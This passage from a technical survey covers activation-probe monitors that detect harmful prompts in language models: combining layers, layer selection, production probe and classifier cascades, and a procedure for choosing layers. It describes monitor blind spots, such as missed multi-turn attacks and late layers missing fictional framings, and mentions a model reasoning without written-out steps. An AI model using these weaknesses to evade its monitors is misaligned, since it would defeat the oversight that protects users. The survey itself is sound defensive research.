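Geometry-Lite has meaningfully higher recall than the best single layer, even though its gain in AUROC on familiar data looks negligible. In the example with a million prompts, a false-alarm rate of 3% means 29,970 false flags. At that rate, the best single layer would catch 564 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and Geometry-Lite would catch 643.

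Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose each of two layers gives a score on which harmful and harmless prompts differ by d standard deviations, and the random variation in the two scores has a correlation of ρ. Averaging the scores increases the difference to

d × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

With d = 2, one layer has an AUROC of 0.92 and catches 37% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Averaging the scores of two such layers raises the AUROC to 0.95 and the catch rate to 49% if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.9, as it might be for neighbouring layers, the average catches only 39%. Combining layers therefore helps most when they make different mistakes.

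Results on new benchmarks are a stronger argument for combining layers. On these, linear probes on all layers beat the best single linear probe by 0.047, compared with 0.013 on familiar data. Difference-in-means did worst on familiar data but caught up on new benchmarks, perhaps because a trained boundary fits the quirks of its training data more closely than an average does. But no combination was reliable on new benchmarks. On the three that Sim and Park considered hardest, Geometry-Lite caught only 29% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate when it had not been trained on the benchmark being tested. A version that used only distances to the class averages caught 38%.

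Sim and Park also tested which of the 39 numbers mattered. The ones measuring how far and how consistently a prompt lay on the harmful side did as well as all 39 together. Measures of how the score changed between layers, or where it first crossed the boundary, added almost nothing. The layer where harm first becomes readable is apparently not very informative for a monitor.

For agents, combining layers raised TACIT's macro-F1 from 80.7 to 86.2 on familiar benchmarks and from 62.6 to 65.7 on new ones. A version that stopped at layer 22 scored 85.3, keeping most of the gain, so a monitor can combine layers and still stop early.

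### Choosing layers with different blind spots

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He et al., USENIX Security 2026) describes a classifier, Sentinel, that reads the activations of several layers together, chosen because they respond differently from one another. The researchers trained a probe at every layer and kept the layers with a high AUROC. They then recorded how each probe responded to harmful prompts disguised in various ways, such as with role-play or a fictional framing. Starting with the most accurate layer, they added another only if its pattern of responses differed enough from the patterns of the layers already chosen.

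In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this procedure selected layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. In the 36-layer Qwen3-4B, early layers still flagged harmful prompts that opened with a fictional framing, while the last layers missed most of them. Early layers' insensitivity to context can thus be useful, because a harmless-looking introduction does less to hide the dangerous words. But this test used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless stories the same layers would have flagged.

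The paper's abstract reports over 94% accuracy under attack, but its detailed results average 90.5% to 93.7% across four benchmarks, depending on the model. On the benchmark meant to test new kinds of harm, accuracy was about 84% but the AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78. Accuracy can stay high when one class is much larger than the other, so the AUROC is more informative.

The training data may explain the weak result. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 prompts with sexual content and 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home. Matching the sentence structure removed one shortcut, but the probes could still separate the two sets by vocabulary at layer 1. The main accuracy tables compare Sentinel with other methods but not with its own best layer, so Sim and Park's study is better evidence of what combining layers adds.

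Combining layers can make deliberate evasion harder, but no monitor described here reliably stops an attacker who sets out to evade it.

### Monitors in production

Developers first used separate language models as monitors. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that such classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

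Probes use far less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe was nearly as robust against attacks as small separate classifiers. Combining it with a separate classifier improved robustness and reduced the compute needed. A probe that reads every layer can still raise alarms over keywords, as He and colleagues found with probes for biological and chemical weapons.

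In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that read a single layer from the middle of the model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They kept the layer fixed and compared ways of combining the scores of individual tokens. The choice of method made a large difference on long prompts. Their findings informed the monitors now running in Gemini.

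Suppose a 50-token attack is hidden in 500,000 tokens of ordinary code. If each attack token scores +10 and every other token −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Using the highest score instead finds the attack, but any one of the half a million harmless tokens could then trigger a false alarm. The researchers selected a probe that uses the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. The table compares how three of their probes, all trained only on short prompts, perform on long ones.

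| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and it flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security. When setting thresholds, the researchers gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

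They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest:

- a score below the lower threshold means the prompt is harmless
- a score above the upper threshold means it is harmful
- for any score in between, Gemini reads the prompt and decides

Using the probe and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide and many overlap. Flash processes the text from scratch instead of reusing the probe's activations, so its mistakes are more likely to be independent of the probe's, as in the favourable version of the example above.

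Monitors that read activations may soon matter more. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to find. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

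### A procedure for choosing the layer

The usual method is to pick the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out prompts from the training source. For one deception probe, this led von Klinski and colleagues to layer 4 of 80, which then failed on most other tests. A better procedure has these steps:

1. Decide which harms the monitor must catch, how soon, and how many false alarms are acceptable. A monitor that reads replies also needs data that mark where the harm begins.
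2. Collect training, validation and test data from different sources. Include harmless prompts with alarming words, and harmful ones without them.
3. Train the same kind of probe at every layer, several times with different random starting values. Train a text-only baseline on the same data.
4. Set each probe's threshold on harmless validation prompts, so that its false-alarm rate stays within the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, 1,000 harmless prompts allow only one false alarm, and a single odd prompt can determine the threshold. With 100,000 prompts, the limit is 100 false alarms, which is much more stable.
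5. Compare recall at these thresholds. For a monitor that should warn in advance, compare how often the first alarm comes before the harm. Reject any layer that does no better than the text-only baseline.
6. Add a second layer to the best one and keep it only if recall rises at the same false-alarm rate. Try distant layers first.
7. Fix the layers and thresholds, then run the monitor once on the test data. Check the false-alarm rate as well as recall, since a threshold can fail on a new source.

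Suppose a team follows the first five steps for a 32-layer model, with 500 harmful validation prompts and a false-alarm limit of 1%:

| Layer | AUROC, familiar source | Recall, new source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.99 | 35% |
| 14 | 0.99 | 71% |
| 18 | 0.99 | 72% |
| 31 | 0.99 | 64% |

With 500 prompts, each recall near 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the team can't tell whether layer 14 or layer 18 has higher recall. If the monitor runs on a separate copy of the model, layer 14 is the better choice, because stopping there saves 56% of the computation, compared with 44% at layer 18. If the monitor reads the model that answers the user, both layers require the same computation, and the team can test whether combining either one with layer 4 or layer 31 raises recall.
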